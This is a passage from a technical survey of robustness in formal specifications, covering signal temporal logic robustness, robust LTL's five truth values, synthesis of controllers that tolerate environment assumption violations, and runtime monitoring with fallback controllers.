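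They found a similar problem in an industrial model of a hydrogen fuel cell system with nearly 4,000 blocks. A yes-or-no input signal fixed the standard robustness at either 0.5 or −0.5, however large the output error was. Output robustness did vary with that error, but neither search found a violation.

Engineers can reduce the problem by dividing each signal by its normal operating range, as *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The value then depends on the ranges they choose. Doubling one signal's range halves its margins, and a different signal may then determine the value.

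### From one trace to a system

A robustness value describes a single trace, whereas g is a worst case over all environments. The theorem of Fainekos and Pappas extends the result to signals within a tube around that trace, but different weather may produce a signal far outside it.

If the designer has a probabilistic model of the environment, the robustness value is a random quantity whose distribution describes the system as a whole. Renganathan studies how this quantity changes over time and how sensitive the probability of satisfying a specification is to small disturbances. The sensitivity depends on how often the value is close to zero. For example, suppose only 3 in 1,000 runs have a value between −0.2 and 0.2. A sensor error of less than 0.2 can then change the verdict on at most those 3 runs, so the probability of success changes by at most 0.3 percentage points.

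### How long and how often

"Always" takes the smallest margin, so the value depends only on the worst moment. If x must stay at or below 5, a trace that reaches 5.3 for a millisecond has the value −0.3, and so does a trace that stays at 5.3 for the full 10 seconds. A trace that peaks at 5.4 for a millisecond has a lower value than either, −0.4. The standard value measures the size of a violation but not its duration or frequency.

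For some equipment, how long a violation lasts matters as much as how large it is. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard for generators connected to the power grid. In any one minute, the voltage may exceed 1.3 times its normal peak for at most 16 milliseconds in total, and 1.7 times for at most 1.6 milliseconds. It may never exceed twice the normal peak. Ordinary STL cannot express such totals, so Chen and colleagues add an operator that means "P holds for at least this much time in total during the interval". A designer could use it to write a weaker assumption that permits brief violations. However, the operator's robustness value is still a margin in the signal, not an amount of time.

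Another approach keeps the language and changes the scoring. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) adds up margins over time instead of taking the largest, with separate totals for the parts of the signal that satisfy the specification and the parts that violate it. This distinguishes a signal that meets a requirement briefly from one that meets it for a long time.

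When the minimum and maximum are replaced, the sign of the score may not match whether the signal satisfies the formula. *Control Synthesis using Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Integral and Derivative Predicates* (2021) gives a signal with the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and the requirement that two consecutive values eventually add up to at least 3. The last two values meet this requirement, but the closest formula using the cumulative score has the value −4. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several other replacements for the minimum and maximum, and adds a measure that combines value and time.

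### Scoring recovery after a disturbance

A designer who expects an assumption to fail briefly may want to require that the system settle again afterwards. STL thresholds are fixed numbers, so this is difficult to express in STL if nobody knows the settling level in advance. Signal first-order logic is richer and also allows statements of the form "there is a level r such that". Chalupa and colleagues provide the first robustness values for the full language. The robustness of a "there is" statement is the largest value over all candidate levels, just as the robustness of an "eventually" statement is the largest value over all moments.

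In their example, each time a mode switches on, a signal must settle within 10 time units and then stay within 0.5 of some level for 8 units. The best level for any 8-unit window is halfway between the signal's highest and lowest points in that window, so the value is 0.5 minus half the distance between them. After the first switch, the signal settles to a constant level and the value is 0.5. After the second, it keeps oscillating, and even in the 8-unit window where it varies least, it ranges from 1.75 to 3.0, so the value is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125.

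These values are for the settling requirement alone, at the moments when the mode switches on. The full specification is an implication, so the rule of taking the larger value applies again. "The mode has just switched on" is a statement of exact equality, so its value is 0 when it is true. The larger of 0 and −0.125 is 0, the only value that does not show whether the specification holds, even though the signal clearly failed to settle. To measure recovery with these rules, an engineer therefore has to find each disturbance, then evaluate the guarantee separately from that moment on.

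## Robust linear temporal logic: five degrees of truth

The arbiter's bus is either locked or free at each step, so there is no margin from which to compute a robustness value. The assumption "the bus is always free" can still fail more or less severely, from a glitch at power-on to a lock that never ends.

In *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, Tabuada and Neider (2015) replace LTL's two truth values with five. Their logic, rLTL, uses the same formulas as LTL, except that a dot marks the temporal operators. The five values come from LTL itself, so the designer does not have to supply error limits, costs or weights.

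### Five values for "always"

The value of "always p" on a trace comes from four yes-or-no questions, each easier to pass than the one before:

1. Does p hold at every step (□p)?
2. Does p hold at every step from some point on (◇□p)?
3. Does p hold infinitely often (□◇p)?
4. Does p hold at least once (◇p)?

We write 1 for each yes and 0 for each no. A yes to one question implies a yes to all the later ones, so a 0 can never follow a 1. This leaves only five of the sixteen four-digit strings.

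| Value | Steps at which p holds | Example for "the bus is always free" |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | All | Never locked |
| 0111 | All but finitely many | Locked for three steps at power-on |
| 0011 | Infinitely many, with infinitely many failures too | Locked at every hundredth step |
| 0001 | At least one, but only finitely many | Free for a day, then locked for good |
| 0000 | None | Locked from the first step on |

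The table lists the values from best to worst. Only 1111 counts as true, and Tabuada and Neider treat the other four values as shades of false.

Tabuada and Neider use a counting argument to defend using five truth values instead of adding more, for example to separate one failure from two. Whether "always p" holds depends only on how many steps violate p, not on when they occur, so they grade its failures by number alone. They also use only distinctions that LTL can express with "always" and "eventually". Formulas with just these two operators cannot detect how long an unchanged state lasts. If the order of the steps does not matter, one can move all the violations next to each other, and these formulas then cannot distinguish a million violations from one.

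The only remaining distinctions are whether the trace has no satisfied steps, a positive finite number or infinitely many, and likewise for violated steps. This gives nine combinations, but an infinite trace must have infinitely many steps of at least one kind, so only five are possible.

Tabuada and Neider find the same five cases in an older classification of temporal properties. It sorts properties by how many finite beginnings of a trace must meet some condition: all of them, all but finitely many, infinitely many, or at least one. They use this classification to define values for LTL's remaining operators.

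### The rule for implication

Suppose the assumption has the value a and the guarantee has the value b. The value of "if the assumption, then the guarantee" is

- 1111 if b is at least a,
- b otherwise.

The implication is fully true when the guarantee fails no worse than the assumption. For "always p implies always q", this gives one requirement for each degree of violation.

| Value of "always p" | What a fully true implication requires of q |
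|---|---|
| 1111 | q holds at every step |
| 0111 | q holds at all but finitely many steps |
| 0011 | q holds infinitely often |
| 0001 | q holds at least once |
| 0000 | Nothing |

The first row is the ordinary conditional guarantee. The second is a recovery requirement. If the environment misbehaves only finitely often, the system must behave correctly from some point on.

In LTL, an arbiter satisfies the implication even if it reacts to one locked step by granting both masters at once at every later step. In rLTL, the assumption has the value 0111, but exclusion holds at only finitely many steps, so its value is at most 0001. The implication takes that lower value, and the arbiter fails its specification.

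The rule can also be expressed with the degradation function g. Let the violation and the loss each be the number of ranks below 1111, so that 0111 counts as 1 and 0000 as 4. Then an implication has the value 1111 on every trace exactly when g(e) ≤ e. These ranks only put failures in order, so a rank of 2 is not twice as bad as a rank of 1 in any practical sense.

In rLTL, unlike in LTL, "if A, then G" does not mean the same as "not A, or G". The four lower values are all kinds of false, so negation turns each of them into 1111. "Not A, or G" would therefore still be fully true after a single locked step, whatever the arbiter did. Oddly, this negation also lets a contradiction have a value above the lowest. If A has the value 0111, so does "A and not A", though that value still counts as false.

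The difference also affects how one recovers the LTL verdict from an rLTL value. Tabuada and Neider state that the first digit of an rLTL value is always the LTL verdict. Anevlavis and colleagues give a counterexample in which p fails at the first step and holds from then on, while q never holds. LTL's "always p implies always q" is true on this trace, but the rLTL value is 0000. To make the first digit match the LTL verdict, one has to rewrite the implication as "not A, or G".

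### What a value below 1111 still guarantees

If the implication's value on a trace is below 1111, it equals the guarantee's value on that trace, so a designer learns how badly the guarantee failed.

For a whole system, a model checker can find the largest truth value that the implication meets or exceeds on every trace. On each trace, the guarantee's value is then at least the smaller of this value and the assumption's. Suppose the result for "always p implies always q" is 0011. Then if p holds infinitely often, so does q, but this result doesn't ensure anything stronger for q, even if p holds at every step. If p holds only finitely often but at least once, q holds at least once.

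### Requests, grants and fairness

The service requirement, "every request eventually gets a grant", is a harder test for the logic because order matters. A request followed by a grant satisfies it, but a grant followed by a request does not, so the counting argument does not apply directly. Tabuada and Neider call this formula, □(r → ◇g), a litmus test. Its four digits answer these questions:

| Digit | Question | Usual name |
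|---|---|---|
| First | Does every request eventually get a grant? | Response |
| Second | If requests occur infinitely often, do grants? | Strong fairness, or compassion |
| Third | If a request stays on forever from some step, do grants occur infinitely often? | Weak fairness, or justice |
| Fourth | If a request is on at every step, does at least one grant occur? | None |

Suppose master 1 switches its request on and off forever and never gets a grant. Strong fairness fails, but weak fairness holds because no request stays on, so the value is 0011. If master 1 instead keeps its request on from the first step and gets three grants and then no more, weak fairness fails too and the value is 0001.

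Researchers had used strong and weak fairness long before rLTL. Tabuada and Neider take the fact that both notions appear here as evidence that the five values are natural. This is better support than the counting argument alone, since nobody chose the values to fit this formula. But it does not show that the differences between the values are the ones an engineer cares about.

### The cost of five values

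Every rLTL formula translates into four LTL formulas, one for each digit, and every LTL formula has an rLTL counterpart. The two logics can therefore express the same properties, and any problem that an algorithm can solve for LTL can also be solved for rLTL. But the translated formulas can be exponentially long when written out in full.

Tabuada and Neider avoid this by building an automaton, a machine that reads a trace step by step, directly from the rLTL formula. If the formula has k distinct parts, the automaton has about 5ᵏ states, compared with 2ᵏ for LTL. "Always p implies always q" has five parts (p, q, the two "always" statements and the implication), so the bounds are about 3,125 states for rLTL and 32 for LTL. As in LTL, model checking takes time exponential in the length of the formula, and synthesis takes doubly exponential time.

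Anevlavis and colleagues reduce the base from 5 to at most 3 for a large class of formulas. In this class, an outermost implication can have any premise, but the premise of a nested implication must not contain "always" or the related operator "release". The four digits are then independent, so a tool can check them one at a time, starting with the weakest requirement and stopping at the first failure. Parts with "always" or "release" contribute a factor of 3, and the others contribute a factor of 2. For the example, the bound falls to about 2³ × 3² = 72 states per check, with at most four checks. The class includes GR(1) and more than 95% of the formulas in the Büchi Store, a public collection.

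### Tests on a brake system and benchmark programs

Anevlavis and colleagues tested the logic with Evrostos, a tool that checks rLTL properties using existing LTL model checkers. Their first case was a published model of an aircraft's wheel brakes. The guarantee was that the brakes never act on a rolling wheel of a moving aircraft unless the pilot is pressing the pedal. The assumption was that electrical power, pump power and hydraulic supply are always normal.

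The researchers planted a fault that made the left pedal's sensor periodically miss a press, and they let the assumption fail a finite number of times, as in a brief power cut. In LTL, the model checker found that the assumption and the guarantee were both false, so the implication was true. In rLTL, the assumption had the value 0111 and the guarantee 0011, so the implication had the value 0011, which revealed the fault.

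An engineer could also have found this fault with LTL, by checking the guarantee separately or by writing the recovery requirement as an extra formula. With rLTL, the original specification is enough, which helps if nobody thought of the extra formula.

The second experiment used 160 formulas from a verification competition, the RERS Challenge, from the years 2016 to 2019.

| Value | Share of the 160 formulas | Number |
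|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 53.75% | 86 |
| 0111 | 13.75% | 22 |
| 0011 | 25.625% | 41 |
| 0001 | 4.375% | 7 |
| 0000 | 2.5% | 4 |

In LTL, all 74 formulas below 1111 would have been false. Of these, 70 could take a value between the extremes, and none of the 70 had the value 0000. Anevlavis and colleagues' conclusion that specifications rarely fail catastrophically is too generous, because 41 of the 70 had the value 0011, which also covers a property that fails at 99 steps in every 100. Robust LTL is more clearly useful for the 22 formulas at 0111, where the designer knows to look for a temporary fault.

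To measure the extra running time, the researchers checked 12 specifications on two models of an automated air traffic control system. The average time over the 24 runs rose from 26.3 seconds with LTL to 66.3 seconds with rLTL, and the longest run rose from 291 to 727 seconds. Both increases are by a factor of about 2.5, which is modest compared with the theoretical bounds.

The last experiment varied the length of a formula about ten "dining philosophers", a standard model of processes that compete for shared resources. Running times for the two logics grew similarly, with rLTL slightly slower. However, to fit the formula into the efficient class, the researchers had rewritten its nested implications as "not A, or G". Those inner premises were then either true or false, with no degrees in between, so the test does not show the running time for a fully robust version of the formula.

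### Extensions to other logics

In *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics*, Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2019) combined the five truth values with two other improvements to LTL. One lets the logic express more properties, and the other lets it set a fixed upper limit on a wait. They showed how to combine any two of the three improvements without increasing the complexity.

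Nayak, Neider and colleagues extended the five values to branching-time logic, which distinguishes what happens in every possible future from what happens in at least one. Researchers have also developed robust versions of logics for multi-agent systems, which describe what a group of agents can achieve whatever the others do, and of probabilistic logics, which bound how likely a behaviour is.

### Finite against infinite

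The value 0111 covers every finite number of violations. A bus that locks once has this value, and so does an arbiter that breaks exclusion a million times before it recovers. A single locked step therefore permits a million double grants. The logic can require the arbiter to recover, but "always p implies always q" sets no deadline.

The value 0011 covers a still wider range of behaviour. If the bus is locked at every hundredth step, the assumption fails 1% of the time. An arbiter that breaks exclusion at the other 99 steps in every hundred still satisfies exclusion infinitely often, so the implication is fully true. It would be fully true even if exclusion held only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the share of correct steps shrinks towards zero.

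An observer can't determine the value by watching a running system either. Once p has both held and failed, the value of "always p" could still be 0111, 0011 or 0001, depending on how p behaves over the rest of the infinite run.

Tabuada and Neider accept this coarseness in return for a logic that works on any LTL specification unchanged. Methods that compare how often the system and the environment fail can distinguish 1% from 99%, but the designer must first define what counts as one error. Anevlavis and colleagues add that it is not always clear which numerical measure will produce the desired behaviour. Both reasons are fair when the question is whether a system recovers at all, but they are weaker for aircraft brakes, where the number of seconds without correct braking matters and engineers can measure it.

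### Several assumptions at once

The value of "A and B" is the smaller of the two values, so it does not depend on how many assumptions failed. If ten assumptions each fail once, their conjunction has the value 0111, the same as if only one had failed.

Tabuada and Neider chose this rule because any other standard rule for "and" would sometimes give a conjunction a lower value than either of its parts. Suppose p and q both fail at the first step and hold at every later step. Then "always p" and "always q" each have the value 0111. Their conjunction also fails only at the first step, so a value below 0111 would be hard to justify. Tabuada and Neider acknowledge that a designer who wants to compare the number of broken assumptions with the number of broken guarantees needs a different rule.

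The argument is less convincing when failures never stop. Suppose p holds only at even steps and q only at odd steps. "Always p" and "always q" each have the value 0011, and so does their conjunction. But p and q never hold together, so "always (p and q)" has the value 0000. The two formulas are equivalent in LTL, but in rLTL the choice between them changes what the system must do when the assumption fails.

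### Assumptions of the form "always eventually"

The "always eventually" statements of a GR(1) specification can take only three values. The value is 1111 if the event happens infinitely often. If it happens only finitely often, the first three digits are 0, because "from some point on, the event always eventually happens" is equivalent to "the event always eventually happens". The value is 0001 if the event happens at least once, but only finitely often, and 0000 if it never happens.

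Suppose a specification assumes that a device on the bus is always eventually ready. If the device is ready a million times and then breaks, the assumption has the value 0001, the same as if the device had been ready only once. The system then has to bring about each of its own "always eventually" conditions only once, which it may have done long before the device broke. Tabuada and Neider point out that this is still more than the ordinary GR(1) implication requires, since that requires nothing once the assumption fails. But if a specification assumes this of twelve devices and one of them is never ready, the whole assumption has the value 0000, and the system is not required to do anything, even for the eleven that work.

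## Building controllers that tolerate a limited number or rate of violations

If one of twelve devices never becomes ready, the designer of an arbiter will usually still want the arbiter to serve the other eleven. The five truth values of robust LTL cannot express this requirement, but some synthesis methods can if the designer specifies what to count. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues) sets out four aims for such methods. The table applies them to the flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes at once.

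| Aim | Meaning | Flight control system |
|---|---|---|
| Be correct | Fulfil the guarantees if the environment fulfils the assumptions | Serve every plane on time when fewer than 100 arrive |
| Don't be lazy | Fulfil the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail | When one plane too many arrives, delay that plane and serve the rest |
| Never give up | If no controller can force success, still try to succeed | Keep serving a large crowd, since the planes may not all have an emergency at once |
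| Cooperate | Allow or help the environment to fulfil the assumptions | Avoid holding planes back until 100 of them arrive together |

Ordinary synthesis from "if A, then G" meets only the first aim. It places no requirements on the system once A fails, and it produces no controller for an unrealizable specification, even though the real environment may be harmless. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues compared eleven approaches in 2014, and none met all four aims.

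### Controllers that make the assumption fail

Synthesis tools sometimes produce controllers that satisfy their specification by making the assumption fail, like the arbiter that never grants anything. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze of six cells. One robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and its only route between them is through the two middle cells. The assumption is that the other robot keeps visiting the remaining two corners, so it never blocks the middle permanently.

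The synthesis tool slugs produced a controller for one of two robots in a maze. The controller waits until the other robot has moved to the upper part of the maze, then parks its own robot in the lower left corner forever. The other robot can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption fails and the conditional guarantee is true, although neither robot completes its task.

Majumdar and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, after any finite beginning of a trace, the environment still has some way to meet its "always eventually" assumptions. In the maze, their algorithm finds a controller that lets the robots pass each other, so both can keep visiting their corners. LTL cannot express this requirement because an LTL formula describes a single trace, and the requirement concerns the whole set of continuations that the controller leaves open. The running time still grows no faster with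 the number of states than in ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

Obliging games, an earlier approach, have a similar requirement, but the system must also reach its goal whatever the environment does, which makes them harder to win. In the maze, no controller would qualify, because the other robot could stop in a middle cell forever. A simpler precaution is to check in advance that the environment can meet its assumptions whatever the system does. The maze fails this check too, because either robot can block the other.

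Environmentally friendly synthesis only stops the system from causing a violation. If the other robot breaks down by itself in a middle cell, the controller again guarantees nothing.

### Counting errors on both sides

For violations that the environment causes, Bloem, Greimel and colleagues (2009), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems*, compare the number of environment errors with the number of system errors. The designer supplies two error functions. One counts the environment's errors on a trace (the violation), and the other counts the system's errors (the loss). Each count never decreases as the trace gets longer, and it may be infinite on an infinite trace.

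A system is robust if finitely many environment errors never lead to infinitely many system errors. It is k-robust if there is a constant d such that, at every point of every trace,

system errors ≤ k × environment errors + d.

In the long run, each environment error then leads to at most k system errors on average. The degradation function satisfies g(e) ≤ ke + d.

Their example is a stricter arbiter than the one with the lockable bus. It must answer every request with a grant at the next step and never grant both masters at once. It cannot do this if both masters make a request at the same step, so the assumption is that they never do. Consider three controllers that behave identically until the first double request:

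- "Drops one" grants master 1's request and then continues normally.
- "Drops both" grants neither request and then continues normally.
- "Stops" never grants anything again.

All three controllers satisfy the conditional guarantee. The table shows how many double requests have occurred by each step and how many of the requests made so far go unanswered under each controller.

| Step | Requests from | Double requests | Drops one | Drops both | Stops |
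|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both masters | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Master 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Both masters | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | Master 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

"Drops one" is 1-robust and "drops both" is 2-robust. "Stops" is not robust for any k, because every later request adds an error even if the masters never break the assumption again. The synthesis tool Lily produced a controller with the same defect. After one double request, it could leave master 2's requests unanswered forever. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues report in *Specification-Centered Robustness* that synthesis tools produced several designs with a "sulk state", which the system enters at the environment's first mistake and never leaves.

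The designer also chooses the weight of each error, and this choice can change which controller is best. If every error has weight 1, a controller that grants both masters at once after a double request is also 1-robust, since it answers both requests and breaks exclusion only once. On a real bus, granting both at once would corrupt a transfer, so the designer should give exclusion errors a higher weight.

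Another choice is how to continue counting after an error. Suppose master 1 makes requests at two steps in a row and gets no grant for either. Starting afresh after the first missed grant discards the second request and results in one error, while keeping that request pending results in two.

In a system with finitely many states, either the system's errors grow at most in proportion to the environment's errors, or finitely many environment errors can lead to infinitely many system errors. Bloem, Greimel and colleagues prove this by looking at loops. A long enough run must return to an earlier combination of controller state and specification state. If the loop between the two visits contained a system error but no environment error, the environment could repeat it forever and cause infinitely many system errors. In a robust system, where this cannot happen, every loop with a system error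 also contains an environment error. The number of combinations limits the length of a loop without repeated states, which limits k, the constant of proportionality.

To find the controller with the smallest k, they solve a ratio game. Each move has a cost for the system and a cost for the environment, and the system tries to minimize the long-run ratio of its total cost to the environment's. To test whether it can achieve a ratio of a/b, the algorithm gives each move the score

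b × system cost − a × environment cost

and checks whether the system can keep its long-run average score at or below zero. For a ratio of 1, each double request adds 1 − 1 = 0 to the score of "drops one" and 2 − 1 = 1 to that of "drops both", so only "drops one" passes. A search over the possible ratios then finds the smallest.

The constant d weakens the result because it allows up to d system errors even when the environment makes none, so the designer has to require ordinary correctness as well. Even then, the first environment error could lead to k + d system errors, so d may matter more than k if the environment rarely makes an error. Bloem, Greimel and colleagues show that d need not exceed the number of state combinations times the largest cost, but they leave minimizing it to later work.

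### Counting broken assumptions

An "always eventually" assumption never fails at any particular step, so there are no individual errors to count. *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2010) therefore compares how many assumptions fail with how many guarantees are lost.

One example is a version of the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. Each needs two chopsticks to eat, so neighbours cannot eat at the same time. A scheduler decides who eats, and it may not interrupt a meal while the philosopher is still hungry. The assumption is that every philosopher who eats eventually stops being hungry, and the guarantee is that every hungry philosopher eventually eats. Suppose philosopher 1 starts to eat and stays hungry forever.

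| Scheduler | Who starves | Guarantees lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lets one philosopher eat at a time | The other four | 4 |
| Lets a pair eat, and waits until both have finished | Everyone outside the pair | 3 |
| Lets two eat, and replaces each as soon as possible | Philosopher 1's two neighbours | 2 |

All three schedulers satisfy the conditional guarantee, but the one synthesized from the plain specification by RATSY, the researchers' own tool, fails to meet three guarantees. Once philosopher 1 has started to eat, at least two guarantees must fail because her neighbours cannot get their chopsticks.

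The scheduler can never determine that philosopher 1 will not finish, so switching strategy after observing a violation would not help. The scheduler has to share out the other chopsticks from the start. For the same reason, a robust system must keep its safety guarantees when a liveness assumption fails. At any finite step the assumption might still be met later, and a system that had broken a safety guarantee would then have done so even though its assumption held.

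A single number is sometimes not enough to compare two schedulers. With seven philosophers, one scheduler might let two eat at a time and another might let three. If one philosopher never finishes, both schedulers can limit the loss to two guarantees. If two never finish, the first can leave five philosophers to starve and the second only four. A designer can therefore set a separate limit for each number of broken assumptions. To synthesize the most robust system, the designer must also rank the possible sets of limits, for example by deciding whether a smaller loss after one failure is worth a larger loss after two.

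The designer could require the twelve-device arbiter to keep serving the other eleven devices when one is never ready, provided that each device has its own assumption.

### Tolerating rare violations without loss

A designer may prefer a controller that keeps its full guarantee as long as violations are rare. Suppose a drone can fly at height 1, 2 or 3 and crashes at height 0. It can climb one level per step, but a gust overrides its move and pushes it down one level. The guarantee is that the drone never crashes, assuming there are no gusts. A drone that cruises at height 1 satisfies this conditional guarantee but crashes in the first gust. A drone that stays at height 3 and climbs back whenever it can will survive two gusts in a row.

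Ehlers and Topcu (2014) synthesize controllers with this kind of resilience. As Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues describe the 2014 definition, a k-resilient system keeps all its guarantees if at most k violations of safety assumptions occur between violation-free periods long enough for the system to recover. The higher drone is 2-resilient with a recovery period of two steps. It can survive thousands of gusts over its lifetime if at most two occur between recovery periods, but it will crash after three in a row.

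Ehlers and Topcu rewrite a GR(1) specification so that an ordinary GR(1) tool can find such a controller. When tolerating violations of one assumption makes it impossible to tolerate violations of another, their method lists every combination of tolerated assumptions to which the designer could not add another without giving one up. Another approach adds recovery moves to a controller after synthesis. These may help after a violation, but they would not make the lower drone cruise at a safer height beforehand.

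Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, instead count disturbances over the whole run. In their games, a disturbance overrides the system's move, as the gust does. The designer lists where each disturbance can lead but does not have to say how often it happens. The resilience of a state is the number of disturbances needed to make the system lose when it plays as well as possible. At heights 1, 2 and 3, the drone's resilience equals its height. Being able to climb back does not increase its resilience, because the gusts might come one after another. A 3-resilient strategy in this terminology is guaranteed to survive only two disturbances, so k is one higher than in Ehlers and Topcu's.

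From some states, no finite number of violations can make the system lose. Neider and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, whose father Donald repeatedly asks her to fetch water in a clay jug. If she sends her brother Charlie, he may break the jug, and a single break is a disaster. If she sends her brother Bob, Donald may get angry, which she can accept any finite number of times but not infinitely often. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong. An optimally resilient strategy achieves the highest possible resilience from every state, so under such a strategy Alice goes herself.

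Dallal, Neider and Tabuada introduced these games and solved them for safety requirements. Neider and colleagues extended the result to a wider range of requirements, including everything that LTL can express. Their algorithm runs an ordinary game solver on parts of the game, and the number of runs grows only linearly. For most of these requirements, the resulting controllers need no more memory than ordinary ones. *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019) studies the same problem in pushdown games, which have infinitely many states and arise in the synthesis of recursive programs.

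### What a finished controller already tolerates

To find out which violations an existing controller can withstand, an engineer can model the environment as a set of states with permitted moves between them, and a deviation as a set of extra moves. The controller tolerates a deviation if its safety property still holds when the environment can also make those moves. Deviations need only include added moves, because removing moves cannot break a safety property.

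The result is a list of the largest tolerated deviations. The list can have more than one entry because two extra moves may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. Checking every combination is slow, since 20 moves give more than a million. A faster algorithm adds every possible move and then finds which ones to remove to restore the property.

Researchers applied this method to models of four systems that were all safe when people followed the expected procedure.

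| System | Safety property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 radiation therapy machine | No X-ray beam unless the flattener, a part that evens out the beam, is in place | Tolerates repeated presses of "enter", but not a switch from electron to X-ray mode via the "up" key |
| Voting machine | An election official cannot confirm a vote | Does not tolerate a voter who enters a password and leaves without confirming |
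| Oyster card fare system | Nobody starts a journey with one card and ends it with another | Tolerates no deviations, even if the cards and gates work correctly |
| Patient-controlled pain medicine pump | No medicine after a power failure | Tolerates some changes of settings and an early switch-off, but not unexpected unplugging |

The Therac-25 gave radiation overdoses that killed several patients. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware that blocked the beam until the flattener was in place. Researchers modeled both machines, and ordinary verification found both models safe. However, only the Therac-20 also tolerated an operator switching to X-ray mode. In the Therac-25, an operator who made that switch could fire the beam before the flattener was in place. When the researchers changed the software to ignore the keyboard until the parts were in place, the new model tolerated exactly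 the same deviations as the Therac-20. The comparison revealed an error that ordinary verification had missed, although the researchers had built their model from published descriptions of the flaw.

The researchers also tested the voting machine against a stricter property, which also forbids the official from selecting a candidate or casting a vote. The machine tolerated the same deviations for both properties, so an official who gets far enough to select a candidate can also confirm the vote without facing another check. The researchers suggest asking for the password again at the confirmation step.

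Controllers synthesized from GR(1) specifications can tolerate some violations without extra design work. Dathathri, Livingston and Murray, in *Identifying and exploiting tolerance to unexpected jumps in synthesized strategies*, consider an unexpected event that moves the system into a different state. If that state can also occur in normal operation, and the jump breaks none of the system's safety rules, the controller can update its memory and continue as if the system had reached that state normally. It still fulfils its guarantees if such jumps happen only finitely often and the environment otherwise satisfies the assumptions.

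### Costs and inputs

The methods differ in how much computation they need and in what the designer has to supply besides the specification.

| Method | Additional input from the designer | Worst-case running time |
|---|---|---|
| Environmentally friendly synthesis | None | Square of the number of states, as for ordinary GR(1) |
| Error ratio | A cost for each error, and a rule for counting after it | Square of the number of states for any finite k, and about the sixth power for the smallest k |
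| Broken assumptions against lost guarantees | A ranking of the acceptable losses | Exponential in the number of separate limits |
| Resilience to intermittent violations | A choice of which violations to tolerate | That of GR(1) synthesis on the rewritten specification |
| Optimally resilient strategies | The possible effects of each disturbance | Polynomially more than for the ordinary game |
| Tolerated deviations | A finished controller, and optional limits on the deviations | Exponential in the product of the sizes of the three models (environment, controller and property) |

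For the error ratio, doubling the number of states in a large specification multiplies the bound by about 4 if any finite k is acceptable, but by about 64 if the designer wants the smallest k. The bound for the smallest k also grows with the square of the largest error cost, so raising the cost of a double grant from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the bound by about 10,000.

Computing the tolerated deviations requires no costs or rankings, but the extra moves can only connect states already in the model. If the model of the medicine pump had no state in which the pump was unplugged, the analysis could not have shown that unplugging it was dangerous.

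## Detecting a violated assumption and adapting at run time

A fixed controller that tolerates violations has to be cautious even when none occur. For example, a drone that always flies at height 3 to survive two gusts also flies there on calm days. An adaptive controller can instead observe which assumptions hold and switch to the best guarantee they still support.

### What a monitor can detect

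A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows and reports whether a property holds. It can report a locked bus at once, but it can never confirm or refute a liveness assumption, such as that a device is always eventually ready. It can't confirm this one because the device may break after any number of successes. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026) note in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* that every finite history has some continuations on which such an assumption holds and others on which it fails.

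A common workaround is to set a deadline. "Ready within 100 steps" is a safety property, so a monitor can detect its violation. But it is a stronger assumption than the original, so a device that takes 101 steps would trigger an unnecessary switch to a weaker guarantee.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

In a physical system, the monitor also has to detect the violation early enough for the controller to respond. ModelPlex (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) generates monitors from a verified model of the system. A proof about the model covers the real system only while that system behaves as the model allows, so ModelPlex turns the model into a condition on successive measurements.

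Suppose a train is travelling at 20 metres per second, 200 metres before a stop signal. The proof assumes that the brakes reduce the speed by at least 1 metre per second every second, which is just enough to stop the train at the signal. If they reduce it by only 0.6, the train is still moving at 19.4 metres per second after one second, and the monitor raises an alarm. An emergency brake can then stop the train in time if it reduces the speed by about 1.04 metres per second every second. If the alarm came only after 150 metres, the emergency brake would need to reduce it by 2.2.

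In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system in normal operation while a simple, verified controller stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the set of states from which that controller can keep it safe, so the complex controller does not need its own proof.

This safety argument relies on several new assumptions. The sensors must be accurate enough to reveal the problem, and the decision module must check often enough and switch fast enough. The simple controller must also be safe from every state in which it might take over, which engineers usually prove with a model of the same physical system. A fallback protects against a failed environment assumption only if its safety proof does not rely on that assumption, so switching controllers does not help the train if the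 simple controller's proof also assumes that the normal brakes work.

### Stacked environment models

D'Ippolito and colleagues (2014), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, extend the idea to several levels, or tiers. Each tier has its own environment model, goals and controller. The top tier makes the strongest assumptions and has the most ambitious goals. The arbiter could have three tiers:

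| Tier | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The bus is never locked | Exclusion, the lock rule, and a wait of at most two steps |
| Middle | The bus is always eventually free | Exclusion, the lock rule, and eventual service |
| Bottom | None | Exclusion and the lock rule |

The controllers run at the same time. When the environment breaks an assumption, the system falls back to a lower tier, and it can move back up once the assumption holds again.

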